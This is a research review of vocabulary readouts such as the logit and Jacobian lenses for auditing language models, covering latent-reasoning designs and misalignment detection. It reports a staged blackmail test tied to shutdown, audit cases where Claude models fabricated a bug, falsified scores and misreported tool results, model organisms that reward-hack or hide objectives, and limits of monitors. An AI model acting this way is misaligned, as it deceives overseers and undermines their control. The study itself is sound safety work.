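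The other model is a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained to reflect on ethical principles. Gurnee and colleagues tested it on 100 role-play scenarios in which its instructions contained a hidden deceptive aim, such as exaggerating legal risks to earn higher fees. The training reduced its deception score from 0.38 to 0.05. Ablating 63 words about ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.23, but the same ablation raised the original model's score to 0.48. The gap between the two models was 0.33 before the ablation and 0.25 after it, so about three quarters of the training's effect remained.

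Here trained honesty largely persisted without the words the researchers had linked to it, and a trained dishonest behaviour might persist in the same way. The researchers suggest that the remaining effect depends on words outside their list or on changes that the lens did not capture. Neither explanation requires the behaviour to have become automatic. The result varied between tests. In the earlier example of honest progress reports, ablation removed almost all of the improvement.

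### Novel plans

The natural reply is that the most dangerous misbehaviour would require flexible reasoning rather than habit. A model that wanted to deceive its developers over a long period would have to deal with unfamiliar people and situations, combine facts in new ways and change its plan when something went wrong. If the proposed rule is correct, that plan should pass through the J-space. The collapse on two-hop questions supports this reply.

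Gurnee and colleagues say they are not comfortable claiming that any sophisticated plan must be represented in the J-space. Their tests of flexible reasoning involve a few steps towards an answer, not plans that continue through many conversations. A plan can also pass through the J-space without being readable, for instance if its central idea has no single-token name.

A new plan can also consist largely of practised steps. A driver going to an unfamiliar address has to think about the route but not about changing gear. Similarly, a model might reason about whom to deceive but word the deceptive message automatically. The lists could then contain words about the goal and the people involved, but none about the deception.

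Even if the reply is right about new plans, it does not cover habits, which can do harm without any plan. A model that always reports failed tests as passed would not need to reason about deceiving anyone. It might have needed words such as "fake" or "hide" to work out the trick the first time, then repeated it until it no longer needed them. In that case, an auditor would be more likely to find those words in copies saved early in training than in the finished model.

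## Can a vocabulary readout follow reasoning done in continuous vectors?

A reasoning model usually writes out its steps before it answers a hard question. Safety monitors read this text, known as the chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. Latent reasoning models pass vectors from one step to the next instead of writing the steps out, so anyone who wants to read the reasoning has to extract words from the vectors.

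### Passing vectors instead of words

An ordinary model picks one token from its output probabilities and feeds that token's vector back in as the next input. In the toy model from the first section, the final activation (2, 1, 0) makes "spider" the likeliest token. If the model writes "spider", its next input is the vector for that word alone, without the weaker signal for "eight". A latent reasoning model feeds in the activation itself:

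next input = g(h_t)

Here h_t is the final activation at step t. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, in which g returns its input unchanged. In *CODI* (2025), g is a small two-layer network. Both models run a fixed number of latent steps, often six, and then write the answer in ordinary text.

Both also learn from written solutions. Coconut starts out writing every step, and its training gradually replaces the written steps with vectors until none remain. CODI trains a single model on written reasoning (the teacher task) and on latent reasoning (the student task). A third term in its training objective pulls the student's activations at a key token towards the teacher's:

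L = α L_teacher + β L_student + γ L_KD

The main attraction of reasoning in continuous vectors is speed, since a few vectors can replace a long text. Hao and colleagues also argue that one vector can hold several possible next steps, which would let a model explore them in parallel.

However, reasoning in continuous vectors leaves no written record. Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues call chain-of-thought monitoring "one of our best current safety techniques" in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* A monitor can check a written chain of thought for suspicious content, even though the chain can misrepresent how the model reached its answer. With Coconut or CODI, the monitor has only the question and the answer.

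The logit lens suits these two designs well. Each latent vector is a final-layer activation, so the lens shows which tokens the model would have been likely to write at that point. Researchers in this area often call the method vocabulary projection.

### Are the latent steps needed?

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 small and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They used one dataset of school arithmetic, GSM8k-Aug, and two of logic puzzles, PrOntoQA and ProsQA. The puzzles ask whether someone belongs to a category, given a chain of rules such as "every yumpus is a terpus".

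First, they cut the latent reasoning short and forced an answer. On average, the answer stopped changing within the first 4 per cent of latent steps on the logic puzzles, but only after 23 to 69 per cent on arithmetic. Replacing each vector with an average over many problems changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points on the puzzles, but lowered it by 6 to 32 points on arithmetic.

So the vectors contributed almost nothing to solving the puzzles that Hao and colleagues had used as evidence of parallel search. A model can solve PrOntoQA without logic by moving, at every branch, to the category with the most onward links.

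Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained models that could answer directly, after written reasoning, or after latent reasoning, which kept the training equal across the three. On the puzzles, latent reasoning then had almost no advantage over answering directly. On arithmetic, it gained 5.9 points in one of the four models and 0.9 in another, and lost slightly in the other two. Much of the apparent benefit of latent reasoning seems to come from training on worked solutions. They read the vectors only on arithmetic, since the vectors made a difference only there.

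### Recovering a worked solution

In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku, and the task is to work out how long 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus take her. The solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. In the Coconut version of GPT-2, the first vector's list includes 3 and 10, and the second vector's list has 30 at the top. The fourth list includes 5 and 8, the fifth has 40 at the top, and the seventh has 70 at the top.

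To look for such patterns automatically, Dilgren and Wiegreffe took the top ten tokens for each vector and searched backwards from the final answer. They counted a solution as found if every number it needed appeared among these tokens, with the inputs to each step in earlier positions than that step's result. Most problems had several acceptable solutions. A looser search also allowed inputs from the question. The table gives the range across the four models.

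| Solution searched for | Found (%) |
|---|---|
| Correct solution, model answered correctly, numbers from the question allowed | 65 to 93 |
| Correct solution, model answered correctly, all numbers must be in the lists | 8 to 65 |
| Correct solution, model answered wrongly, numbers from the question allowed | 24 to 36 |
| Best of five solutions to unrelated problems, numbers from the question allowed | 2 to 8 |

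The low rate for unrelated solutions shows that the lists don't just contain enough numbers to match any solution. But the second row shows how much the search depends on the question. In three of the four models, the lists mostly contained results, not the numbers that produced them. They rarely contained signs such as + or ×, so a reader has to infer how the numbers are related.

Part of the difference between right and wrong answers arises because the search requires the correct answer to be among the top ten tokens at the answer position. This is always true when the model is right, but it held in only 47 to 56 per cent of cases when the model was wrong. The other wrong-answer cases could not count as found, whatever the vectors contained.

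Longer solutions were harder to recover. The recovery rate fell from 99 per cent for two-step solutions to 38 per cent for five-step ones in the Coconut version of GPT-2, and from 85 to 20 per cent in the CODI version.

A monitor won't have the correct solution to compare with, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tried to build a solution from the lists. They took the top number for each vector, listed the calculations that could produce it, and tested these by changing the question. In one problem, Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer, and the top number for one vector is 17. Both 22 − 5 and 5 + 22 − 10 give 17 (the question also contains a 10). When they changed the 5 to a 6, the first formula gave 16 and the second gave 18. The vector's top number changed to 16, which supports the subtraction.

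When each step had to pass at least one of three tests, this method found a complete solution for 93 per cent of the correct answers from the Coconut version of GPT-2. When each step had to pass all three, it found one for 67 per cent. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers, so a missing solution could warn that the answer is unreliable. The tests show that a number in the list changes with the question as the formula predicts, but not that the model uses the number to reach its answer.

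### When 0.5 and 5 look the same

Many numbers take several tokens, so vocabulary projection can't show them whole. For the backward search, Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore use the first non-zero integer token to represent the whole number, so "5" counts as 0.5.

Suppose a 2-litre bottle fills 4 glasses equally, and the question is how much 6 such glasses hold. The solution is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 and 0.5 × 6 = 3. Under the rule, a vector whose readout is "5" followed by one whose readout is "3" matches this solution. The first readout would also be "5" if a 20-litre container filled 4 buckets, since 20 ÷ 4 = 5, although that amount is ten times as large. Someone who saw only "5" and "3" for the first problem might also wrongly reconstruct the calculation as 5 − 2 = 3, using the 2 in the question, and still get the right answer.

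The rule can also cause misses. If a tokeniser splits 0.5 into "0", "." and "5", a vector about to produce the number might favour its first token, "0", just as "blackmail" appeared as "black". The search would look for "5" and miss the number.

The lists were also ambiguous in some real cases. One solution required 6 + 15 = 21 and then 21 × 4 = 84. The model answered 84, but the lists contained 210 and 2100, not 21. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model may have computed (6 + 15) × 4 in one step, or that it represented 21 but the projection decoded it incorrectly. In another problem, "30" probably stood for 30 per cent.

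They conclude that their success rates are a lower bound, because the search missed some valid solutions. The integer rule could also produce false matches, although the low match rate for unrelated solutions suggests accidental matches are uncommon overall. The method that builds solutions from the lists avoids the rule by using only problems with distinct, single-token numbers, which left 460 of the 1,194 problems.

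### Does the model use the readable numbers?

Cywinski and colleagues tested this on a CODI version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using problems with exactly two intermediate values. The third latent vector held the first value and the fifth held the second. Replacing either vector with an average from other problems with the same value left accuracy unchanged, while an average from problems with different values lowered it. Changing the value in the fifth vector led the model to give the matching answer much more often than inserting a random vector did, but not in most cases.

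They then averaged away the specific numbers in the question, so that the model almost never answered correctly. Restoring the latent vectors raised accuracy to about 20 per cent, compared with 55 per cent normally. Vectors from different problems with the same intermediate values raised it equally. This is good evidence that the model uses the numbers the lens shows, at least on these templates.

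A readable pattern is weaker evidence without such tests. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) compared latent reasoning models with a control that has extra positions for thinking but passes no vectors between them. On arithmetic, the control's lists contained correct intermediate values more often than CODI's did. Both models may still compute these values, since the control can do so in its ordinary layers. But finding the values in the lists doesn't show that a model reasons by passing vectors between positions.

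Removing the latent steps affected these models very differently. Coconut's accuracy fell from 36 to 8 per cent on arithmetic but stayed at 98 per cent on logic puzzles. A Coconut variant trained with its stages partly mixed up improved from 31 to 39 per cent on arithmetic without the steps.

### Models that repeat their layers

Another kind of latent reasoning model sends each token through the same block of layers several times before predicting the next token. Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters, runs a block of four layers repeatedly, often 16 times or more. Ouro-2.6B runs its whole stack of 48 layers four times.

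Whether a state in Huginn looks meaningful can depend on the lens used to read it. Lu, Yang and colleagues (*Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, 2025) gave Huginn short sums and read its states with the logit lens and with a "coda lens", which first applies the model's last two layers. For the same state after the fourth repeated layer, the logit lens gave "inc", "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens gave "6", "5" and "1". After the first repeated layer, the logit lens gave numbers and the coda lens gave words like "answer".

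They also checked whether Huginn calculated step by step in 67 sums it had solved. If so, the intermediate result should rise in the list before the final one. Both rose early, and the final result ranked higher at first. They found little evidence of a latent chain of thought, but note that their lenses might have missed a subtler one.

The Jacobian lens needs changes too. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) first fitted it to the final state, as on an ordinary model. On Ouro, this lens showed only punctuation for the first three passes. They then fitted a separate lens to the end of each pass and asked the model about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". The lens for the first pass showed words such as "boots" and "shoe", and the lens for the second showed "Italy", which the original lens would have missed.

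In Huginn, each lens worked only for the one or two repetitions just before the state it was fitted to. Using several lenses, Wang and Reid could read an unstated answer, "Tokyo", from the second or third repetition onwards.

Interventions can mislead in a similar way. Each pass in Ouro tends to rebuild the original content, so an edit has to cover all remaining passes. If an auditor ablates a word in only one pass and the answer stays the same, the model may have restored the word in a later pass.

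More passes don't necessarily mean more reasoning steps. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) reports vocabulary readouts from eight looped models after every pass. In six of them, the top choice for 76 to 89 per cent of answer tokens was already final after the first pass. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) finds that the repeated blocks tend to go through the same stages as an ordinary model's layers on each pass.

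Repeated passes can also carry forward a vector's length, which most readouts normalise away. In small models that Sharma and Vu (2026) trained for *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, this length grew into the tens of thousands without directly affecting the readout. Resetting it barely changed the models' predictions, so its growth was mostly harmless in this case.

### Larger models and other training

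Dilgren and Wiegreffe used two base models of different sizes, GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and Llama (1 billion). With CODI, the share of verified solutions differed between the two by at most 8 points. With Coconut, the share was up to 49 points lower for Llama. Size may not be the reason for that drop, because the Coconut version of Llama also depended least on its vectors, and its accuracy was 10 points below the published figure.

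In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied models of up to 8 billion parameters. The vocabulary readout's top token matched the corresponding written step 38 per cent of the time. A linear map trained to convert latent vectors into the activations of written steps brought the two much closer together, which suggests that the vectors hold content the readout misses. Training such a map requires written steps.

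Training method may matter more than size. Coconut and CODI both learn from written solutions, which probably encourages word-like vectors. Cywinski and colleagues expect that reinforcement learning without written solutions could produce vectors that are harder to read with the logit lens. Dilgren and Wiegreffe have a similar concern about models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining.

The most direct evidence comes from *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout* (2026), in which Lam-Muir trained a looped model with only 30 million parameters on 2,000 artificial facts and no human language. The model answered nearly all of 340 new questions, which required linking up to ten facts. The answer appeared abruptly in the logit lens, and it appeared later for longer chains, but the intermediate entities never appeared. This shows that a model can solve multi-step problems without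 readable steps, but it doesn't show that training without language is the cause. Lam-Muir notes that another study could read intermediates in a two-step task.

Training can also encourage readable latent steps. *SIM-CoT* (2025) trains each latent step to correspond to a written one, partly to keep the reasoning interpretable.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with at most a few billion parameters, on tasks whose steps researchers know in advance. It doesn't show how well a readout would follow a frontier model that was planning or deceiving someone in continuous vectors. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites a September 2026 Fortune article about reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient architecture. Safety experts worried that this architecture makes models harder to control, but such reports are not evidence about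 what a vocabulary readout of Astra would show.

A future model might also write out some reasoning steps and keep others latent. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a theoretical construction in which a looped model writes only every L-th step. With L = 5, a monitor reading the text of a 100-step argument would see 20 steps and need another method for the remaining 80.

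## What misaligned behaviour have vocabulary readouts detected, and what does an empty result mean?

Most published detections come from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which applies the Jacobian lens to Claude models under audit and to two models trained to misbehave. In several cases, suspicious words appeared in the readout before the model had written anything suspicious. It is harder to say how often the lens would miss such behaviour, because the researchers usually knew what they were looking for.

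### A staged chance to blackmail

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that day. Gurnee and colleagues read the lists at selected positions before the model had replied. At the emails about the affair, they found "leverage", "scandal" and the fragment "black". At the news of the shutdown, they found "threat", "survival" and "preservation". Just before the model's turn, "leverage" appeared again, along with "threatening" and "murder".

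The words "fake" and "fictional" also appeared in the readouts early in the prompt, which suggests that the model had recognised the emails as invented. To test whether this affected its behaviour, the researchers ablated the lens vectors of 28 tokens, such as "fake", "scenario", "simulation" and "testing", at every position in the readable layers. They ran each of six versions of the prompt 30 times.

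| | Normal model | Test-related words ablated |
|---|---|---|
| States in its reasoning that this is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

In most of the ablated runs, the model still refused and gave ethical reasons, so its good behaviour did not depend only on knowing that it was being tested. But in a small share of runs, that knowledge seems to have prevented misbehaviour.

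Neel Nanda's review of the paper offers a more mundane explanation. Ablating the vector for "testing" makes the model less likely to write "testing", whether or not it still recognises the test. Because the model's later output depends on what it has already written, suppressing a sentence like "this is a test" could change its behaviour by itself. Nanda still expects some effect beyond this, because the unmodified model never attempted blackmail, even in runs where it did not mention a test.

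The published figures allow a rough check of that last point. About 52 of the 180 normal runs contained no statement about a test, compared with about 175 runs with the ablation. If all 13 blackmail attempts were among those 175, the rate was 7.4 per cent. At that rate we would expect about four attempts in 52 runs, and the chance of seeing none is about 2 per cent. So the absence of a statement about a test probably doesn't fully explain the blackmail attempts. However, the runs share six prompts, so they are not fully independent. Removing 28 directions may also have impaired the model's judgement in some unrelated way, which ablating 28 unrelated words could test.

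### Cases from audits

Anthropic's researchers used the lens on several transcripts while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one transcript, the model failed to find a bug in an operating system kernel, then decided to insert one itself and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the text turned towards this plan, and "fake" at the verb "add", before any word related to deception had appeared in the text. "Fake" then stayed in the lists while the text went back and forth between fabricating a bug and making another honest attempt to find one.

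The word "panic" may have come from the subject matter, since it is the ordinary technical term for a kernel crash, but Gurnee and colleagues read it as an emotional reaction. A search for bugs would not explain "fake" in the same way.

The same audit found three more cases. The model edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, and "manipulation" appeared as it typed the false values. It replaced a tool's wrong result with the correct one without telling anyone, and "secret" appeared immediately after the wrong result. It also had a second agent approve an action and then treated the approval as a human's, and "fake" and "fraud" appeared in the lists.

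An auditor could have found the misaligned act in all four cases by reading the transcript. The lists add evidence about how the model interpreted the act. For example, a model that edits a score file might have misunderstood the task, but this is less likely if "manipulation" appears in the list.

The lists were most useful where the transcript was puzzling. An auditing agent told Claude Opus 4.5 to search the web for anything it was curious about, then returned invented results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored these results in its reply and described made-up research progress instead. At tokens within the search results, the lens showed "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison", without anyone having chosen words to look for, so the model had apparently taken the results for a prompt injection. Nanda had not thought of this explanation when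 first reading the transcript, and counts the case as strong support for using the lens to generate hypotheses.

### Two models with known flaws

Nobody knows for certain what a readout of a production model should show. Model organisms, which researchers train to have a particular flaw, partly solve this problem.

MacDiarmid and colleagues fine-tuned a model on synthetic documents describing specific ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it with rewards on coding tasks, where it learned to cheat often and became misaligned in broader ways. Safety training improved its behaviour in conversations, but the misalignment persisted in coding work. Gurnee and colleagues tested a copy of the model after each of these three stages, along with a clean baseline.

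All four copies received 40 ordinary coding prompts. Half asked for a function for the user's own system, and half showed a test that the code had to pass. One prompt asked for a program to check credit card numbers. The researchers forced the reply to begin with "I" and read the lens at that word. The baseline's list contained "code", "request" and "prompt". The other three copies' lists contained "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick", although the prompt gave them no opportunity to cheat.

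The researchers counted how often words from a fixed list about deception reached the top ten across all 40 prompts. Almost none did in the baseline, but many did in the other copies, on both kinds of prompt. The count was lower when they averaged over the first 20 tokens the model wrote freely, so part of the signal depends on forcing the "I".

No copy showed any signal on prompts unrelated to code. An auditor who tested this model only in conversation would have seen no sign of a problem in the readout lists, even though the model cheats on a large share of its coding tasks.

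Marks and colleagues built a model with a hidden objective, which is to write replies that suit the supposed biases of reward models (the models that score replies during training). One supposed bias is a preference for chocolate in recipes. The model also conceals this objective. Gurnee and colleagues gave it neutral prompts ("What is 17 times 23?"), prompts that touch on a bias (a recipe for banana bread) and questions about itself. For all three kinds of prompt, "reward" and "bias" were among the top 25 words in the readout at the start of the reply. They never appeared there in a baseline model without the objective.

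Neither word appeared in the logit lens readout at the same positions in the same model, so this audit would have produced an empty result with that lens. Yet the logit lens does almost as well as the Jacobian lens on two-hop facts.

Nanda finds the hidden-objective result much more impressive than the cheating result. Nanda thinks the cheating model's broad misalignment probably has a prominent direction that is easy to detect, whereas human researchers took a long time to discover the hidden objective. Still, most of the list was words like "ai", "chat", "assistant" and "bot". A reader who didn't know the objective would have had to pick out "reward" and "bias", and might have taken "bias" to mean prejudice.

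### Traces of the training text

Recent reading could also explain both results. After a model reads thousands of documents about cheating, words about cheating may appear in its lists because of those documents, whether or not the model is going to cheat.

The cheating model's lists already contained many of these words before reinforcement learning made them more common, so the documents explain only part of the signal. For the hidden-objective model, the paper says only that it was trained to believe in the biases, but the training text very likely contained the words "reward" and "bias".

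If the words appear in the lists because the training text names the flaw, these results are weak evidence that readouts would detect a flaw the model learned without such text. For example, a model can learn to cheat because cheating is rewarded, without training on any text about cheating.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained small models, of about a billion parameters, to each have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines when the subject is military. They used seven training methods for each quirk. Some models learned from documents that convey the quirk, some from example conversations, and some from pairs of better and worse replies. One method mixed such pairs into the model's original training data, which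 is closer to how a real flaw might arise.

A quirk may be easier to detect in a model that shows it more often, so the researchers adjusted the training until the models with each quirk showed it about equally often. They then took the average difference between a trained model's activations and those of the model it was trained from. They applied the logit lens and the Jacobian lens to this difference and added up the probabilities of quirk-related words among the top 100.

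The scores varied widely between training methods, and no method produced the most readable model for every quirk. The version with integrated training data scored at or near the bottom with two other tools, activation oracles and steering, but comparatively well with the logit lens on the Italian food quirk.

Distillation, in which a fresh model learned only from another model's replies, made the quirks much harder to find. Activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about activations, identified the quirk in 16 per cent of attempts on the distilled models and 41 per cent on the directly trained ones. Szablewski and colleagues report similar trends for both lenses. They suggest that ordinary model organisms are easy to read partly because their training text has an unnatural style, which leaves a trace that a student trained on normal-looking replies doesn't inherit.

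This is a reason not to rely on any single model organism, but it doesn't show how well a readout detects a flaw that no word names. "Submarine" and "Italian" are common words, and the experimenters knew to look for them. They also had the original model for comparison, which an outside auditor often lacks. A harder test would use a flaw taught only through rewards, such as giving up slightly too early on long tasks.

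### Measuring evaluation awareness with two words

Reading the lists by hand is slow, and readers may find what they expect. A numerical score avoids both problems. Gurnee and colleagues built one for evaluation awareness from two words, "fictional" and "simulation". They took the average log-probability that the lens assigns to these words, subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words such as "recipe" and "guitar", and averaged the result over the readable layers.

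They tested the score on about 94,000 positions from audits of Opus 4.6, each at the start of a model turn. To label the positions, they used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe an activation in free text. A second model read the descriptions and flagged 198 positions where Opus 4.6 seemed to know it was being tested but didn't say so. On these and 594 unflagged positions, the two-word score had an AUC of 0.853. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen flagged position scores higher than a randomly chosen unflagged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

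Three further checks mostly came out as they should:

- Steering the model towards "this is a test" raised the score on all six sets of evaluations, and steering it towards "this is an ordinary conversation" lowered it.
- Rewriting evaluation prompts to look like real requests lowered the average score on all eleven sets, eight of them by a statistically significant amount.
- Twelve of 16 evaluations scored higher than real coding sessions, but only ten scored higher than real conversations.

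The AUC measures agreement between two readouts of the same model, and an NLA's description can be wrong. Nanda points out that both methods rely on how the model represents words, so they might share some errors. Only 0.2 per cent of positions are flagged, so a threshold that falsely flags 5 per cent of the rest would produce about 4,700 false alarms for at most 198 real cases.

Gurnee and colleagues mention that "fictional" might also become active in a discussion of novels. In another of their experiments, the word often ranked highly at the start of Claude's turn when Claude was instructed to play a character such as a demon or a poet. A user who asks for role-play could therefore raise the score even outside a test.

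### The same score with known labels

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it believes it is being evaluated. This let them label individual prompts without relying on another readout. They taught the model this rule with about 164,000 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that behave this way, then trained it not to mention evaluations or the symbol in its reasoning.

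How often the symbol appears depends on whether the model treats the prompt as an evaluation. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5 per cent of answers when the instructions did not mention testing and in 94 per cent when they said that this was an evaluation. When the instructions said that this was not an evaluation, the symbol appeared in less than 1 per cent of answers on every benchmark in that comparison. Without any instruction about testing, it appears mainly on prompts that look like exam questions, and seldom on prompts that look like safety tests.

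The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations before it. They fitted the Jacobian lens on the original Qwen model so that the lens could not learn the symbol's new meaning. They then computed 22 scores. One was the two-word score. Another used longer word lists and subtracted the probability of words about real use from that of words about evaluation. The table gives the AUC just before the model starts its reasoning.

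| Prompts | Two words | Longer lists |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

The two-word score was hardly better than guessing on three of the four sets. The longer lists did better, but 0.717 is probably a little optimistic because it is the highest of the 22 scores and comes from the position where the lens worked best. BBH is also a doubtful test, because the first word of the prompt predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. Probes and activation oracles were not reliable either.

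This failure may be partly due to how the model organism was trained. The Jacobian lens ranks words that a model is disposed to say, and Donnelly and colleagues had trained their model not to mention evaluations, which could have weakened the directions the lens reads. But penalising a production model for mentioning tests might have the same effect, so the case is relevant to real audits.

The result also complicates the explanation based on training text. The organism was trained on some 90 million tokens about models that recognise evaluations, yet the lens did not reliably show when it recognised one. Training documents may make certain words appear in a model's lists generally, without making those words a good guide to what the model is processing at a given moment.

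### Choosing the words beforehand

Any automatic search needs a list of words, and whoever writes it has to guess which words will indicate the flaw. In the blackmail test, a search for "blackmail" would have found nothing, because only the fragment "black" appeared. The researchers chose their 28 test-related tokens from words that had already appeared in the same six prompts, so the list could work less well on others.

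The honesty training described earlier shows how much a carefully chosen list can leave out. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 mid-task, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles. The model became more honest even in tests that never asked it to reflect. To find the words responsible for the change, they compared the lists from before and after training, took the tokens that had risen most, and kept those about ethics, reflection and the model's own thinking.

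Ablating the 63 words chosen in this way undid only part of the improvement on the role-play scenarios, even though the researchers had two advantages that an auditor usually lacks: a copy of the model from before the training and a word list made for this particular test.

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, used preset words on Minerva-7B, an Italian model. They wrote 124 pairs of prompts in twelve categories of professional risk, each pairing a risky request with a safe one that differs in a few words. The model treated both prompts alike in 79 pairs, either complying with both or refusing both. The researchers compared the highest lens score among words that signal compliance with the highest among words that signal caution. After correction for multiple tests, the risky and safe prompts differed on this measure in only two categories.

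The empty results in the other ten categories could mean that the model did not notice the risk, that it noticed but the preset words were the wrong ones, or that about ten pairs per category were too few. An empty result alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

A comment under Nanda's review describes a small test of the lens on a Qwen2.5-7B model that silently follows hints in its prompts. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this, while a method that only counts the words in the text scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance, so the lens may have found little that the text did not already contain.

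A longer list of suspicious words catches more flaws but also produces more accidental matches. If an auditor reads a transcript of 1,000 tokens at ten layers and keeps the top 25 words each time, the readout has 250,000 entries. If these were random draws from a vocabulary of 200,000, a list of 100 suspicious words would match about 125 of them. Real entries are far from random, and words related to the conversation's topic displace most others, so the true number could be much lower or higher. The auditor can only find out how many matches are normal by reading harmless transcripts of the same kind in the same way.

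### What a clean result is worth

To take invented figures, suppose that 10 per cent of the models an auditor examines have a certain flaw, and that the readout falsely flags 5 per cent of those without it.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have the flaw, and a readout catches 80 per cent of them, so 20 pass. Of the 900 harmless models, 855 also pass. A model that passes then has a 20 in 875 chance of having the flaw, or 2.3 per cent, well below the 10 per cent chance before the readout.

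Now suppose that only half of the flaws put recognisable words in the lists. The readout catches 80 per cent of those, and 10 per cent of the rest. It catches 40 of the first 50 models and 5 of the other 50, so 55 flawed models pass. The chance that a model with a clean result has the flaw is 55 in 910, or 6.0 per cent. In general, if the readout catches a share c of flawed models,

P(flaw, given a clean result) = 0.10 × (1 − c) / (0.10 × (1 − c) + 0.90 × 0.95)

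| Flaws that put words in the lists (%) | Caught overall (%) | Chance of a flaw after a clean result (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 2.3 |
| 75 | 62.5 | 4.2 |
| 50 | 45 | 6.0 |
| 25 | 27.5 | 7.8 |
| 0 | 10 | 9.5 |

Nobody knows the figure in the first column. Tests on model organisms whose flaws correspond to obvious words can improve only the estimate of the 80 per cent figure.

Repeating the test helps little if many flaws leave no words in the readout. A second clean result from an independent reading lowers the chance that a model is flawed from 2.3 to 0.5 per cent if all flaws leave words, but only from 6.0 to 5.0 per cent if half do. In the second case, 45 of the 55 flawed models missed by the first reading have flaws that leave no words, and the second reading misses nearly all of those 45 again. A different kind of tool would help more than a second reading.

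A suspicious result is more informative than a clean one. If half the flaws leave words, the readout flags 45 flawed models and 45 harmless ones, so a flag raises the estimated chance that a model has the flaw from 10 to 50 per cent, whereas a pass lowers it only to 6 per cent.

The true detection rate may be lower than 80 per cent. An AUC does not by itself determine how many cases a detector catches at a given rate of false alarms. But if the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.853 corresponds to catching about 44 per cent of cases with 5 per cent false alarms, and an AUC of 0.717 to catching about 20 per cent. At a 20 per cent detection rate, a clean result would leave an 8.6 per cent chance of a flaw.

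Detectors can catch fewer cases than they would if their scores followed bell curves. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, reports a probe for falsified results with an AUC of 0.979. With bell-curve scores, that AUC would mean catching about 79 per cent of cases at a 2 per cent false-alarm rate, but the probe caught 56.8 per cent. At a 1 per cent rate, it caught 18.9 per cent instead of about 71. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), an activation oracle, a probe and the model's own account had median AUCs between 0.91 and 0.94, yet each caught only about 40 per cent of lies about a hidden goal at a 2 per cent false-alarm rate. None of these detectors is a vocabulary readout, but there is no obvious reason why a vocabulary readout should do better.

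The calculation also holds only if the auditor examines the model in a situation where the flaw is active. In 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, and in the worst case Claude Mythos 5 disregarded strong evidence that it was on the real internet. The audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and they had never included an exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution.

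Anthropic also examined the models' activations afterwards. For Mythos 5, the analyses weakly suggested that its statements about being in a simulation did not always match its internal state, or overstated its confidence. The summary of the findings does not name the methods, so the incidents are not a test of the Jacobian lens. But no readout, however sensitive, could have shown the words for this behaviour in transcripts where the model had no occasion to behave that way.

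## What do other tools find that a list of words misses?

Auditors can also use tools that describe an activation without reducing it to a list of single tokens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the Jacobian lens with two of them, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and natural language autoencoders (NLAs).

### An automated auditor with three readouts

Gurnee and colleagues gave an AI investigator, a copy of Claude Opus 4.6, six transcripts from the same model and eighteen claims about the model's internal state during them. The investigator had to decide whether each claim was true. It could request a readout of the activation at any token. The readout was the Jacobian lens's top 25 words, SAE features or an NLA's description, depending on the condition. A language model then scored each answer out of ten, half for correctness and half for the quality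 of the evidence.

The test and its correct answers come from the paper that introduced NLAs, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026).

| What happens in the transcript | Claims | Jacobian lens compared with NLA |
|---|---|---|
| The model declines to blackmail an executive | 4.6's suspicion of a test: 1 | About equal |
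| It writes a couplet ending in "rabbit" | 4 | About equal |
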